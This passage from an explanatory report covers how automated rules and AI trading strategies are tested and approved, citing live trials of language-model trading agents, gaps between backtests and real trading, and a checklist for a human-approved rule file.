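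These figures count edits to public collections, so they don't show how often companies change their own copies. As a rough guide, they support a first review within two months and regular reviews afterwards, even for rules that seem settled.

Each revision also needs its own replay. In a rule for detecting misuse of Amazon cloud access keys, one edit was supposed to restate a condition but reversed it. Replaying the old and new versions side by side would have exposed the error.

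### What live trials of AI traders found

Much of the public evidence on how AI systems perform after a backtest comes from trading trials. Most of the agents in these trials chose each trade themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about fixed strategies written by AI.

Many of the AI models in two trading trials lost money. In Alpha Arena, a contest that ended in November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost 42–59%. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models started with $10,000 each on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. All six lost money over 34 days, by 13.8% on average.

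Success in one market may not carry over to another. Ren and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 had the best stock returns in *LiveTradeBench* (2025) but lost more than 30% on prediction markets. *LiveTradeBench* also found that high scores on general AI tests did not translate into trading skill.

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 trading methods on data from 2025. They then ran 14 of these with simulated money on a live exchange from June to September 2026, and four with real money for the last four weeks. In the backtest, 23 of 24 machine-learning methods made a profit, while all eight reinforcement-learning and language-model methods lost money. In simulated trading, only two of eight machine-learning methods made a profit, while all six reinforcement-learning and language-model methods did. The market had also changed, with Bitcoin falling 8% in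 2025 and rising 30% during the simulated trading.

Yu and colleagues also backtested the 14 methods on the same days as the simulated trading, so that changes in the market couldn't explain a difference in returns. Each method's returns in the two tests still differed by 6.25 percentage points on average. Ten methods did better in simulated trading than in the backtest, so the backtest was unreliable but not consistently too optimistic. Qwen had the largest gap, gaining 11% in the backtest and 38% in simulated trading. Some of that gap may be chance, because a language model can make different decisions each time it runs. But the eight machine-learning methods used fixed random seeds, and their returns in the two tests still differed by 4.9 points on average.

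The next table compares returns over the four weeks of real-money trading.

| Method | Backtest | Simulated money | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | +0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen | +6.18% | +10.10% | +3.72% |
| Holding Bitcoin | +11.63% | +11.63% | +11.63% |

None of the four methods beat holding Bitcoin. The simulated returns were on average only about 9% closer to the real ones than the backtested returns were. One possible reason is that the gap between intended and actual prices was about six times as large with real money as in the simulation.

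A four-week trial run can reveal bad prices and faulty orders, but it is too short to measure skill, because a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from four weeks of returns has a standard error of about 3.6.

Larger deployments can reveal problems that a test of one agent would miss. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts through which LLM agents traded real cryptocurrency for three weeks in early 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. All the agents used the same model, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. A backtest of a single agent at recorded prices would leave out the effect of many agents buying at once.

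A second fleet, which mostly traded simulated money at live prices, made a profit on 41% of its trades, compared with 50% for similar human traders. The exchange forces traders to close a position when losses on borrowed money grow too large. These forced closures ended only 3.2% of the fleet's positions but accounted for 74% of its gross losses. Of these forced closures, 62% came from a single combination of user settings that covered about 11% of positions. A replay with typical settings might never have tested that combination.

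Live trials are less useful for finding causes. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), a study of the first fleet, notes that its strongest causal evidence came from replaying scenarios with different prompts before launch. In the live run, users, prices and instructions all varied at once.

### The approval file

Someone outside the team should be able to check the decision to adopt a rule using only the records. Ren and colleagues propose a similar test for individual trades by AI agents, and found no study that kept all the records the test requires. US bank supervisors issued new guidance on financial models in April 2026, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. A reviewer should therefore demand a file with at least the following items, illustrated with an invented fraud rule.

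| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule version | Full text of version 14, its digital fingerprint, and the version of the software that enforces it |
| Record | Payments from January to June 2026, with two days of logs missing; versions 11 and 12 were in force |
| Labels | Disputes received by 31 August; outcomes of blocked payments from a 1% random release |
| Trial count | 212 candidate rules, logged by the replay software |
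| Sealed-test result | Caught 41 of 50 frauds (82%, with a 95% interval of about 69–90%); holdout opened once |
| Known gaps | No year-end sales in the record; two conditions never came true; no test against thieves who split payments |
| Approver | Name, date and reasons for accepting the known gaps |

The team should record the results of the shadow run and each later stage, along with the dates of the withdrawal rehearsal and the next review. A missing entry should count against the rule, as a missing day does in the Basel test.

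The approver should be a person with the authority to refuse the rule and to withdraw it later. The approval covers only the version in the file, so any later edit needs new approval.
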